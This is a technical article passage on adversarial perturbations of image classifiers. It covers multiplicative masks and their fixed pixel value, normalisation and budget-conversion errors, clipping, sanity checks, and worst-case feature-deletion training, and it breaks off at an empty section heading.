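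A positive factor also cannot move a pixel across the fixed value. After centring, white ink can fade towards mid-grey and the black background can lighten towards it, but neither can pass it. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the threshold at 0.5, its output would therefore not change under any centred perturbation with positive factors, however strong.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a classifier of this kind as a toy example. The rounding reduces its accuracy only a little, and it withstands additive perturbations up to an ε of about 0.5. On the raw pixel scale, however, multiplying a white pixel by 0.4 would reduce it to 0.4, which the classifier would round to black. A tester who used only the centred scale would miss this weakness.

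### Masked images are not always darker

Yang and Ji write that a masked image is always darker than the original. On the 0-to-1 scale, this is true of every pixel that the mask changes, but it is false in their MNIST experiments, where a mask brightens every pixel below mid-grey, including the whole background.

The choice of scale strongly affects average brightness. Suppose a mask sets a random half of the values in MNIST images to zero. On the raw pixel scale, the average falls from 0.1307 to about 0.065. On the centred scale, it rises to about 0.315. On the standardised scale, it stays at 0.1307 because the mask replaces pixels with the dataset average.

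*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) gives a practical reason to prefer that last result. Cutout is a training method that sets a randomly placed square of each image to zero, and the paper recommends normalising the data about zero first so that the squares have little effect on the batch statistics. These are averages and spreads over a batch of images, which many networks use to rescale the values inside their layers. Masks that make every training image darker or lighter would shift those statistics from their values on unmasked images.

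Yang and Ji's remark does hold for their experiments on SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of house numbers, which they fed to the network on the 0-to-1 scale. Their idea of doubling the mask so that it can also brighten pixels makes sense on that scale too. After centring, a mask can already brighten the background, and with μ = 0.5 a factor of 2 would send a black pixel to −0.5 and a white one to 1.5, both out of range. An ordinary mask keeps every pixel in range as long as μ is between 0 and 1, because each pixel ends up somewhere between its original value and μ.

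### How the fixed value changes the first-order rise

The change to a pixel is now (m − 1)(x − μ), so the linear approximation becomes

largest multiplicative rise ≈ r · Σ|(xᵢ − μ)gᵢ|.

Each pixel's gradient is weighted by the pixel's distance from the fixed value instead of by its brightness. Take the earlier example again, with x = (0, 0.4, 1), g = (5, 1, −0.5) and r = 0.04:

| Fixed value | Rise from black pixel | Rise from grey pixel | Rise from white pixel | Total |
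|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 0.036 |
| 0.1307 (MNIST mean) | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.017 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.100 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.114 |
| 1 (white) | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.224 |

Centring at 0.5 roughly triples the total, from 0.036 to 0.114, with no change to the image, the network or r. Nearly all of the increase comes from the black pixel, which has the largest gradient and which multiplication could not change before. The best factor for all three pixels is now 0.96, so the best attack on this image is a 4% reduction in contrast.

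The additive perturbation with ε = 0.02 gave a rise of 0.13, only slightly more than the centred multiplicative one. The two rises are close because black and white pixels are both 0.5 from mid-grey, so a limit of r lets each change by up to r/2, which here is 0.02. On an image with only black and white pixels, a centred multiplicative perturbation is an additive perturbation with ε = r/2. The difference in the example comes only from the grey pixel, which the additive perturbation can change by 0.02 and the centred one by only 0.004.

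MNIST images are nearly black and white, so centring the pixel values removes most of the difference between multiplicative and additive perturbations. Yang and Ji's masks on MNIST amount to adding about 0.5 to some background pixels and subtracting about 0.5 from some stroke pixels. Their MNIST results are therefore weak evidence about multiplication itself.

The same calculation gives the r needed to match a given ε across MNIST. If gradient size is unrelated to brightness, r must equal ε divided by the average distance from the fixed value, which made r about 7.7 times ε on the raw pixel scale. Using Eykholt and colleagues' proportions, the average distance is about 0.21 with the fixed value at the MNIST mean, so r is about 4.7 times ε. At mid-grey the distance is about 0.47 and the multiple about 2.1, and at white they are about 0.87 and 1.15. A claim that a network withstands multiplicative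 perturbations up to r = 0.2 therefore means little without the value of μ.

These are upper estimates, because some of the best changes would push a black pixel below 0 or a white one above 1, and clipping would cancel them. Clipping also removes part of the predicted rise for additive perturbations.

### The same network on two scales

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) built a pair of networks that clearly shows the role of the shift. Their paper, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, is about saliency maps, which are pictures of how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer.

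They first trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on MNIST images with values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for images with values from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, but they adjusted the constants that the first layer adds to its sums. If w is the set of weights leading to one unit and s is the shift in the inputs, the constant b changes to

b′ = b − w · s.

The shift adds w · s to the unit's sum, and the new constant subtracts it. The two networks therefore gave the same output for every image, and both were 98.3% accurate. Their gradients with respect to the pixels were also identical.

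One common saliency method multiplies the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel. The resulting maps differed between the two networks, even though both computed the same function. The same product of pixel value and gradient determines the first-order rise from a multiplicative perturbation, so the finding also applies to attacks. An additive attack would work equally well on both networks, but a multiplicative attack on the inputs could not change black pixels for the first network or white pixels for the second.

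Kindermans and colleagues also tried a shift that varied from pixel to pixel, in the shape of a checkered box, and the box appeared in the saliency map. Programs that subtract the average training image from every input also apply a shift that varies by pixel, which gives each position its own fixed value. For MNIST, multiplication would still be unable to change some of the background. The corner pixels are black in practically every digit, so their average is 0 and their fixed value is still black.

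A tester can choose which pixel value μ stays unchanged, whatever scale the network uses, by calculating μ + m(x − μ) from the raw values and normalising the result before passing it to the network. Inkawhich's tutorial code already uses this order for FGSM. It converts the standardised image back to the 0-to-1 scale, adds the perturbation, clips the result and standardises it again. Replacing the addition with a multiplication would make black the fixed value. If someone also left out the conversion, the fixed value would be 0.1307, and the program would still run without an error.

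### Whitening mixes the pixels

For CIFAR-10, Yang and Ji used a more complicated normalisation, ZCA (zero components analysis) whitening. They took it from *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), which trains networks on additive perturbations chosen without using labels. Whitening removes the correlations between pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (2009), Krizhevsky wanted a model to learn more interesting regularities than this similarity.

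Let z be the list of pixel values after subtracting the mean of each, and let C be the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of values varies together. Whitening multiplies z by a matrix W,

y = Wz,

so that the entries of y are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The covariance of y is WCWᵀ, so this requires WCWᵀ to be the identity matrix. Many matrices satisfy the condition. ZCA picks one that is symmetric, which gives

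W = C^(−1/2).

Whitening rotates the data to its principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the images vary. It then divides each component by its standard deviation and rotates the result back. Because of the final rotation, a whitened image still looks like an image. Krizhevsky's examples keep their edges, while areas of fairly uniform colour become zero.

Each entry of y combines a pixel with its neighbours, across all three colour channels. Multiplying the entries of y by separate factors and converting back gives

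x′ = μ + W⁻¹MW(x − μ),

where M is a diagonal matrix that holds the factors. Standardisation is the special case in which W is diagonal too, with entries of 1/σ. Then W⁻¹MW is just M, and the scale cancels as before. With whitening it does not cancel unless all the factors are equal, so masking one entry of y changes many pixels.

Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose that both have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, with a correlation of 0.88. The whitening matrix and its inverse are then

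W = [6.25, −3.75; −3.75, 6.25] and W⁻¹ = [0.25, 0.15; 0.15, 0.25],

with a semicolon between rows. If the pixels are (1, 0.7), their distances from the mean are (0.5, 0.2), and the whitened values are (2.375, −0.625).

| Whitened values | Resulting pixels |
|---|---|
| (2.375, −0.625), no mask | (1, 0.7) |
| (0, −0.625), first value masked | (0.406, 0.344) |
| (2.375, 0), second value masked | (1.094, 0.856) |

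Masking either whitened value changes both pixels. Masking the second value brightens both pixels and pushes the first pixel above 1, which is out of range. An ordinary mask with μ = 0.5 could only move these pixels towards mid-grey.

Whitened images also have blocked entries, but these no longer correspond to any particular brightness. They occur wherever y is zero, which in Krizhevsky's examples is in the flat areas of a picture. A whitened mask would hardly change a clear sky, whether light or dark, but it could change edges and textures a great deal.

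Yang and Ji's masks therefore blackened pixels on SVHN, turned them grey on MNIST, and altered patterns spread over several pixels on CIFAR-10. If masks work better on one of these datasets than on another, the reason may be the input scale rather than the images.

### A test of the choice

Yang and Ji do not compare the 0-to-1 and −0.5-to-0.5 scales on MNIST, so their results cannot show whether centring helped. The comparison would take little compute, but it would need some care.

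Changing the input scale also changes how easily a network trains, so a fair test would feed the network the same scale in every run and change only μ in the formula for the mask. Testing three values of μ would separate the likely explanations. A mask can erase strokes but not change the background when μ = 0, draw on the background but not erase strokes when μ = 1, and do both halfway when μ = 0.5. Similar accuracy from training with μ = 0.5 and μ = 1, with both beating μ = 0, would support Yang and Ji's view that masks need to reach the background. If all three gave the same accuracy, that would mean centring was unnecessary.

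The perturbations would also have to be the same size. Masking a whole image typically changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 9.4 when μ = 0 and 13.5 when μ = 0.5, calculated from the MNIST mean and standard deviation. Any advantage of centred masks could therefore come from their perturbations being over 40% larger. Masking fewer pixels in the centred runs would correct for this.

The nearest existing evidence comes from random masks. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and, for half of the training images, filled a random rectangle covering between 2% and 40% of the picture. Filling a rectangle with one colour is the same as applying a zero mask with that colour as the fixed value. They tried several fills and measured the error on unaltered test images, averaging over five runs:

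| Fill | Test error |
|---|---|
| No rectangle | 5.17% |
| White | 4.85% |
| Black | 4.62% |
| ImageNet mean colour | 4.35% |
| A random value for each pixel | 4.31% |

Every fill reduced the error. Black rectangles reduced it by 0.55 percentage points, and mean-colour rectangles reduced it by 0.27 points more. The standard deviations were between 0.07 and 0.18 points, so the difference between the two fills is probably real, but it is smaller than the benefit of erasing at all. Masks chosen to mislead the network could behave differently from random rectangles.

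The result also doesn't explain why the mean colour did better than black. The reason may be that the fill is close to the average of the data, or that it is halfway between black and white. These are almost the same colour for photographs, since the ImageNet averages are all near the middle of the scale, but for MNIST the average is 0.13 and the midpoint is 0.5. Adding a run with μ = 0.1307 to the comparison would therefore help distinguish the two explanations.

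## Keeping a perturbation within its stated size and the pixel range

A program that perturbs normalised pixel values may change the raw pixel values by more or less than the stated size, or it may produce values outside the valid pixel range. Neither error stops the program, so the only sign of a mistake may be a misleading accuracy figure.

### How normalisation shrinks an additive budget

Many programs standardise the red channel of CIFAR-10 using a standard deviation σ of 0.2023. If such a program applies ε = 8/255 after standardisation, a raw red value can change by only 0.2023 × 8/255, or about 1.6/255, because converting back to raw values multiplies the change by σ. This is about a fifth of the stated limit. To allow a raw change of 8/255, the limit on the standardised value has to be 8/255 divided by 0.2023, or about 0.155.

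| Input scale | σ | Raw change if ε = 8/255 on this scale | Limit that allows a raw change of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 8/255 | 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.5 | 4/255 | 0.063 |
| Standardised MNIST | 0.3081 | 2.5/255 | 0.102 |
| Standardised CIFAR-10, red | 0.2023 | 1.6/255 | 0.155 |
| 0 to 255 | 1/255 | 0.03/255 | 8 |

Applying ε to standardised pixel values without converting it first makes a classifier look more robust than it is. For example, the MNIST network in Inkawhich's tutorial is 16.5% accurate at ε = 0.3 on raw pixel values. Applying 0.3 to the standardised values would change the raw values by at most 0.092, and the network is still 90.6% accurate at a raw ε of 0.1. A tester who forgot the conversion would therefore report an accuracy of about 91% instead of 16.5%.

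In adversarial training, the mistake is harder to spot because the training and test attacks often use the same code. The network then appears to withstand changes of 8/255, even though neither attack made a change larger than 1.6/255.

The σ in the conversion should be the one the program uses. The value 0.2023 is roughly the average standard deviation within a single CIFAR-10 image, while the standard deviation across all the training pixels is about 0.247. For programs that use 0.247, the unconverted budget would be 2.0/255. A multiplicative limit r needs no conversion.

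### Why no single number converts an ℓ2 budget

An ℓ∞ budget converts exactly, because each colour channel can have its own limit of ε/σ. An ℓ2 budget sets one limit for the whole image. If v is the change to the standardised values, the raw change to value i is δᵢ = σᵢvᵢ, where σᵢ is the deviation of that value's channel. The condition that v has an ℓ2 size of at most ε then becomes

Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)² ≤ ε².

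If all the deviations are equal, the permitted raw changes form a ball of radius σε. If the deviations are unequal, the permitted changes form an ellipsoid that extends further in the channels with larger deviations.

For CIFAR-10 the difference is small. The usual deviations for green and blue are 0.1994 and 0.2010, so a standardised budget of 0.5 allows a raw change of 0.101 in the red channel alone or 0.100 in the green channel alone. But if one channel had a deviation of 0.25 and another 0.05, the two limits would differ by a factor of five. Someone who needs a single standardised radius can divide the raw budget by the largest deviation to get a ball that stays inside the budget, or by the smallest to get one that contains all of it.

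Whitening distorts the budget far more because it mixes pixels. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, a budget of ε on the whitened values allows a raw ℓ2 change of 0.4ε if both pixels brighten equally, but only 0.1ε if one brightens as much as the other darkens.

### The pixel range after normalisation

Raw values run from 0 to 1, so normalised values run from

−μ/σ to (1 − μ)/σ.

These are the correct clipping limits, and they differ between channels. A common mistake is to keep clipping to [0, 1] after adding standardisation. Every value below 0 then becomes 0, the dataset mean, and every value above 1 becomes 1, one standard deviation above the mean.

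| | MNIST | CIFAR-10, red |
|---|---|---|
| μ and σ | 0.1307 and 0.3081 | 0.4914 and 0.2023 |
| Correct limits for the standardised value | −0.42 and 2.82 | −2.43 and 2.51 |
| Raw value of black after clipping to [0, 1] | 0.131 | 0.491 |
| Raw value of white after clipping to [0, 1] | 0.439 | 0.694 |

After this, an MNIST digit is still visible as a mid-grey figure on a dark grey background, with less than a third of its original contrast. A CIFAR-10 photograph is damaged more. All red values from 0 to 0.491 become identical, as do all those from 0.694 to 1, and the other two channels lose similar ranges, so the shadows disappear completely.

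A black pixel in the photograph changes by 0.491, almost 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. Accuracy would probably fall sharply even at ε = 0, and a tester could easily mistake the effect of the clipping for the effect of the attack.

Clipping to the correct pixel limits cannot push a perturbation over its budget, because the original image is in range and clipping either moves each perturbed value towards its original or leaves it alone. The order in which a program applies the budget and the pixel range doesn't matter for an ℓ∞ budget. It may change the result slightly for an ℓ2 budget, but either order satisfies both limits. Shrinking an in-range perturbed image towards the original also keeps it in range, because each new value lies between two in-range values.

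### Which factors keep a pixel in range

The formula for a multiplicative perturbation about μ, x′ = μ + m(x − μ), can be rearranged as

x′ = (1 − m)μ + mx.

If m is between 0 and 1, x′ is a weighted average of μ and x, with weights 1 − m and m, so it lies between them. If μ and x are both between 0 and 1, x′ is too, and the mask never needs clipping. The fixed value μ must be in this range because a factor of 0 sets every pixel to μ.

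Factors above 1 can take a pixel out of range. With μ = 0.5 and m = 1.04, a black pixel becomes 0.5 − 1.04 × 0.5 = −0.02, and a white one becomes 1.02. The largest factor that keeps a pixel in range is

- μ/(μ − x) for a pixel darker than μ
- (1 − μ)/(x − μ) for a pixel brighter than μ.

On the raw pixel scale, where μ = 0, only the second case arises and the largest factor is 1/x. A factor of 1.04 then pushes only stored values of 246 and above out of the pixel range. With μ = 0.5, it pushes values of 0 to 4 and 251 to 255 out of range. Few pixels in an ordinary photograph are that dark or that bright, but most pixels in an MNIST digit are.

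Clipping the perturbed image to the pixel range keeps the perturbation within the limit on m, because the clipped value lies between x and x′ and so equals x times a factor between 1 and m. But on centred MNIST, clipping cancels any factor above 1 for black and white pixels, which are already at the ends of the range.

### Budget lost to clipping

Clipping can leave an additive perturbation smaller than intended. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) considers a program that scales random noise to a chosen size, adds it to an image and clips the result. For example, the perturbation (−0.03, 0.04, 0) has an ℓ2 size of 0.05. When it is added to the pixels (0, 0.5, 0.8), clipping keeps the first pixel at 0, the minimum value. This reduces the perturbation to (0, 0.04, 0), which has a size of 0.04.

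The remedy is to scale the noise up before clipping, in this case by 1.25. For a whole image, the right multiplier η has to satisfy

size of [clip(x + ηδ) − x] = ε.

Raising η also increases the amount of clipping, so earlier programs searched for the right η by trial and error. Rauber and Bethge found an exact method. Each pixel's squared change grows in proportion to η² until the pixel reaches black or white, and then stays constant. The total plotted against η² is therefore a series of straight segments. The program sorts the pixels by the η at which each one reaches its limit, finds the segment that contains ε², and solves for η there. The method also works for other measures of size that sum the changes over all pixels, but it doesn't cover ℓ∞.

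Clipping can make a perturbation much smaller. If an image contains only black and white pixels and the noise is equally likely to go up or down, about half of the changes point out of range, so clipping removes them. This halves the squared ℓ2 size, so the ℓ2 size falls to about 71% of what the tester intended. Rauber and Bethge do not measure the effect on accuracy. The same loss occurs with raw and standardised pixel values, but a program that works on standardised values needs to convert the range limits before clipping.

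Failing to clip images to the pixel range seems to have little effect on measured accuracy. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested adversarially trained networks using PGD with and without the pixel-range restriction. Removing the restriction lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43.2% to 43.0% and left it at 95.1% on MNIST. The largest drop, from 98.1% to 96.1%, was on a version of MNIST with every pixel rounded to black or white. In a few other cases the unrestricted attack was slightly weaker. The tests used only additive perturbations and one kind of network, but they suggest that a missing range check is a much smaller fault than an ε that is five times too small.

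### Two procedures that work

Making normalisation part of the model avoids conversions. The attack then perturbs raw pixel values, uses ε as stated, and clips them to the range 0 to 1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this so that its results are in the original image coordinates.

Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different Gaussian noise, and returns the most common answer. It also provides a guarantee that, with high probability, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below R can change that answer:

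R = (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. R is proportional to s, so it has the same units as the noise. Adding the same noise after dividing the pixel values by 0.225 would give a radius of only 0.07 on the original pixel scale.

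Cohen and colleagues therefore added the noise before standardising the image, which they did in a dedicated first layer. With this order, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 stored levels to one value, or of about 8 levels to each of 1,000 values.

Cohen and colleagues had to depart from the raw pixel scale when they compared their method with rival ones, because the rival networks took preprocessed images as input. In one comparison, the preprocessing divided every CIFAR-10 channel by 0.225, and the rival networks' training budgets were 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51. Multiplying these budgets by 0.225 converts them to 0.035, 0.141 and 0.565 on the raw pixel scale. The largest is therefore only slightly above the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, although its value on the preprocessed scale is about five times that number. Cohen and colleagues warn that the CIFAR-10 radii from such a comparison are not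 comparable with those elsewhere in their paper.

The alternative is to attack the standardised values and convert the budget, step size and pixel limits to match. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* defines the budget ε on raw values, divides both ε and the step size α by each channel's σ, and clips to the range from −μ/σ to (1 − μ)/σ. It estimates μ and σ from up to 512 random training images and keeps σ at or above 0.000001 to prevent division by zero if a channel is constant.

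It is easy to forget to convert the step size. If a program correctly raises the limit on standardised red values to 0.155 but still takes 7 steps of 2/255 from the original image, the steps add up to only 0.055. That is a raw change of 2.8/255, so the attack can never use its full budget. The financial-imaging study converts its steps correctly, but takes only ten steps of ε/10, with no random start. This is a fairly weak form of PGD, because a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. The 7 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 add up to 14/255, well over the budget of 8/255, so a pixel can change direction and still reach the limit.

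The two procedures should produce the same images for attacks that use only the sign of the gradient. Moving the normalisation into the model divides each entry of the gradient by σ, which is positive and so doesn't change the entry's sign. An ℓ2 attack also uses the relative sizes of the entries, so its results can differ a little when the standard deviations are unequal.

The second procedure doesn't work if the normalisation depends on the image. Ding and colleagues, following Mądry and colleagues, standardised each CIFAR-10 image by its own mean and standard deviation. A perturbation changes both, so there is no constant σ to divide by, and the normalisation has to be inside the model.

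Not every paper ties its budget to raw values. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) speeds up PGD by stopping it once it starts to repeat the same perturbations. The paper defines ε as a distance from an image that is "already preprocessed and scaled", and its algorithm never clips to the pixel range. Taken literally, an ε of 8/255 would allow a change in raw values of 8/255 for a network that takes raw inputs, but only 1.6/255 for one that takes standardised inputs.

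Their results are probably still sound. They attacked networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers, at the budgets for which RobustBench reports robustness. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were within 3% of RobustBench's, and all but one of those on ImageNet were within 1%. A budget five times too small would have produced much higher accuracies. But a reader who reimplemented the attack from the definition alone could easily get the budget wrong.

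### Errors that changed published results

The clearest case of a normalisation error comes from optical flow, the task of estimating how far each part of a scene moves between two video frames. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) re-examined an attack by Ranjan and colleagues that pastes a small printed pattern into both frames. Ranjan and colleagues had scaled the inputs of two networks to the range −1 to 1, but those networks had been trained on values from 0 to 1 with the mean of each colour channel subtracted.

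The wrong scale is twice as wide, so it roughly doubled the contrast of every image. Schrodi and colleagues measured the average error in the estimated motion, in pixels, with the pattern in the worst position for each image:

| Network and input scale | No attack | 102 × 102 pattern | 153 × 153 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC, wrong scale | 14.52 | 94.51 | 197.00 |
| FlowNetC, training scale | 11.50 | 52.66 | 51.99 |
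| FlowNet2, wrong scale | 11.82 | 27.59 | 43.14 |
| FlowNet2, training scale | 10.07 | 12.40 | 13.36 |

On the correct scale, FlowNetC is still highly vulnerable, so the earlier study's main finding stands. But FlowNet2 is less vulnerable than it had appeared. The smaller pattern more than doubled its error on the wrong scale but raised it by only 23% on the correct one. This mistake came from a mismatch between training and testing and made the networks look weaker than they are, whereas an unconverted ε makes them look stronger.

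Other implementation errors can have effects just as large. *AttackBench*, a project that compares attack software, scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result that any tested attack achieves. The score comes from plotting accuracy against the size of the perturbation:

optimality = (A₀ − A)/(A₀ − A*),

where A is the area under the curve for the attack in question, A* is the area for the best attack on each image, and A₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds. A useless attack scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

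Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that nominally the same attack, a widely used adaptive version of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They say that such gaps often come from details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss function. They also found attacks that crashed because of faulty initialisation or wrong label numbers. They do not name normalisation as a cause, so their findings show that attack software needs checking in general, but not how common scale errors are.

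*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), the longer paper behind that summary, covers 102 implementations and reports five programming errors. It also notes that many programs return the last perturbed image they computed, even when an earlier one was better. The benchmark instead keeps the best image and measures its distance from the original independently of the attack's own code. This independent measurement would immediately reveal a budget set on the wrong scale.

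### Changing coordinates and changing the data

Normalisation is a change of coordinates. If ε and the pixel limits change with it, the attacker can produce exactly the same images as before, and a network that computes the same function is exactly as robust. Changing the images but not ε gives the attacker a different problem.

Ding and colleagues show how much difference this can make. They altered the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images while keeping them recognisable, then trained new networks on each version and tested them on that same version. They kept the perturbation budgets at 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

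For MNIST, they blurred each digit by averaging over small squares and then took the brighter of the blurred and original values at each pixel. This adds grey edges to the strokes. For CIFAR-10, they pushed pixel values towards black and white with the formula

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p).

At p = 2 the image is unchanged. At p = 4 a pixel at 0.6 moves to 0.72, and as p grows without limit every pixel becomes black or white.

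| Version of the data | Ordinary training, clean images | Adversarial training, clean images | Adversarial training, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, blurred over 5 × 5 squares | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, blurred over 8 × 8 squares | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
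| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, black and white only in each channel | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original CIFAR-10 and p = 16, the accuracy of ordinary training falls by about two points, while accuracy under attack rises by 36 points. The networks trained on saturated images solved an easier problem, because a change of 8/255 can no longer make a value near black hard to distinguish from one near white. They did not become better at resisting changes to ordinary photographs.

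For any finite p, the saturation formula is reversible apart from rounding, so it could also serve as a change of coordinates. The budget would then have to vary with brightness. At p = 4, a small change to a saturated value x̂ corresponds to a change 4|x̂ − ½| times as large in the original, a factor that rises from zero at mid-grey to two at black and white. Ding and colleagues used the same ε for all values, which made each saturated version a new dataset.

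The same applies to a linear rescaling. In another test, they multiplied the contrast of black-and-white MNIST by 0.79 about mid-grey and again left ε at 0.3. Relative to the contrast of the digits, this is like raising ε to 0.38. Accuracy under attack was still 98.5%, presumably because the two grey levels were now 0.105 and 0.895, and a change of 0.3 could not bring either to the midpoint.

It is less clear why the other versions differ so much. Saturated images are closer to the edges of the pixel range, which leaves less room for perturbations, but the test without range limits suggests that this isn't the reason. The distance between classes doesn't fully explain the differences either. When Ding and colleagues scaled the original MNIST so that its classes were as close together as those of the 5 × 5 blurred version, accuracy under attack was 94.9%, compared with 89.6% for the blurred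 digits. The differences also aren't limited to PGD. A method that proves robustness could not rule out an error rate of 3.00% on black-and-white MNIST and 37.70% on the original.

A robustness figure should therefore come with a description of the images as well as a perturbation budget. Subtracting 0.5 from MNIST images shifts every pixel value equally, so additive results carry over exactly. If the digits are rounded or blurred, or the contrast of photographs is changed, results on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

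### Checks before training

Most of these errors show up within minutes on a single batch of images, before any time goes into training.

1. Print the smallest and largest values that enter the network. Standardised CIFAR-10 red values should lie between −2.43 and 2.51. If they lie between 0 and 1, either the standardisation is missing or something has clipped them.
2. Run the attack with ε = 0, or with every factor equal to 1, and turn off any random start. The accuracy should match the ordinary test accuracy exactly. For a network that someone else trained, it should also match the published figure, which would catch the kind of mismatch that Schrodi and colleagues found.
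3. Convert the perturbed images back to raw values and measure them with separate code. No value should be below 0 or above 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the largest change should normally be equal to ε, apart from tiny numerical errors. A largest change of 1.6/255 when ε is 8/255 means that the conversion is missing.
4. For a multiplicative attack, divide x′ − μ by x − μ and check that the result is within r of 1. Leave out pixels very close to μ, where the division is unreliable, and check separately that they have hardly moved.
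5. Attack the same batch twice, once with normalisation inside the model and once with converted limits, from the same starting point. With a sign-based attack, nearly all the pixels should agree. A few may differ where the gradient is so close to zero that numerical error changes its sign.
6. Raise the budget until the attack must succeed. An additive ε of 0.5 or a multiplicative r of 1 is enough, since either can erase the picture entirely. If accuracy is still well above chance, the attack itself is failing, and a good result at a smaller budget would mean nothing.

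## Training on worst-case masks

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop, and that attack can be a mask. This idea is older than the term "adversarial example". In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained classifiers to withstand the deletion, or setting to zero, of the K most damaging features of each input. They had in mind camera pixels that fail after training and words that disappear from spam as spammers change their style. On the raw pixel scale, deleting K features means multiplying the image by a mask that is 0 at those features and 1 elsewhere.

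### Which pixels the adversary deletes

Their classifier is linear. It computes w · x, the sum of the pixel values with one weight for each pixel, and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. If the true label y is also +1 or −1, the product y(w · x) is positive when the answer is right. This product is the margin. Training uses the hinge loss,

max(0, 1 − y(w · x)),

which is zero for margins of 1 or more and rises in a straight line below that.

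Pixel j contributes ywⱼxⱼ to the margin, and deleting the pixel removes exactly that contribution. The adversary therefore deletes the K pixels with the largest values of ywⱼxⱼ. A black pixel contributes nothing, whatever its weight, so deleting it gains nothing. Take four pixels with y = +1:

| Pixel | Value x | Weight w | Contribution ywx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
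| Light grey | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| White | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The margin is 0.7 and the loss is 0.3. With K = 1, the adversary deletes the white pixel, which cuts the margin to 0.1 and raises the loss to 0.9. With K = 2, it also deletes the mid-grey pixel, so the margin falls to −0.4 and the classifier gets the image wrong. Deleting the light grey pixel would help the classifier, because that pixel lowers the margin.

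The earlier first-order formula for multiplicative perturbations gives the same ranking. Where the hinge loss is above zero, its gradient with respect to pixel j is gⱼ = −ywⱼ, so multiplying the pixel by 0 raises the loss by −xⱼgⱼ = ywⱼxⱼ. This is exact for a linear classifier, even for a change as large as deleting the pixel.

### From a game to a single minimisation

Training has to find weights that do well after the adversary has responded to them:

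minimise over w: ½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ) + sᵢ).

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, C sets how much errors on the training images count, and sᵢ is the sum of the K largest contributions in image i. The adversary chooses a mask separately for each image.

The awkward part is sᵢ, which is itself the result of a maximisation. There are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 pixels out of 784. Sorting finds the best choice for any given weights, but the weights are still changing. Globerson and Roweis use linear-programming duality to rewrite the maximum as a minimum:

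s = minimum of Kz + Σⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ ywⱼxⱼ.

One can read z as a threshold counted once for each allowed deletion, and vⱼ as the amount by which pixel j's contribution exceeds that threshold. In the example with K = 2, the best threshold is 0.5 and only the white pixel exceeds it, by 0.1, so s = 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1, the sum of the two largest contributions. Both parts of the problem are now minimisations, so a solver can handle them together as a quadratic program, with a squared term in the weights and linear constraints. The problem is convex, so the solver finds the best possible weights.

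The program needs one vⱼ for every pixel of every image, which comes to 78,400 for 100 digits and 47 million for the whole MNIST training set. The larger number is too many for a standard solver. Globerson, Roweis and two co-authors describe a faster method in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The method sorts the contributions to find the worst mask for the current weights, computes the slope of the loss on the masked images, and uses the slopes collected so far to choose new weights. This is adversarial training with an exact inner attack, which is not possible with neural networks.

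### Digits with missing pixels

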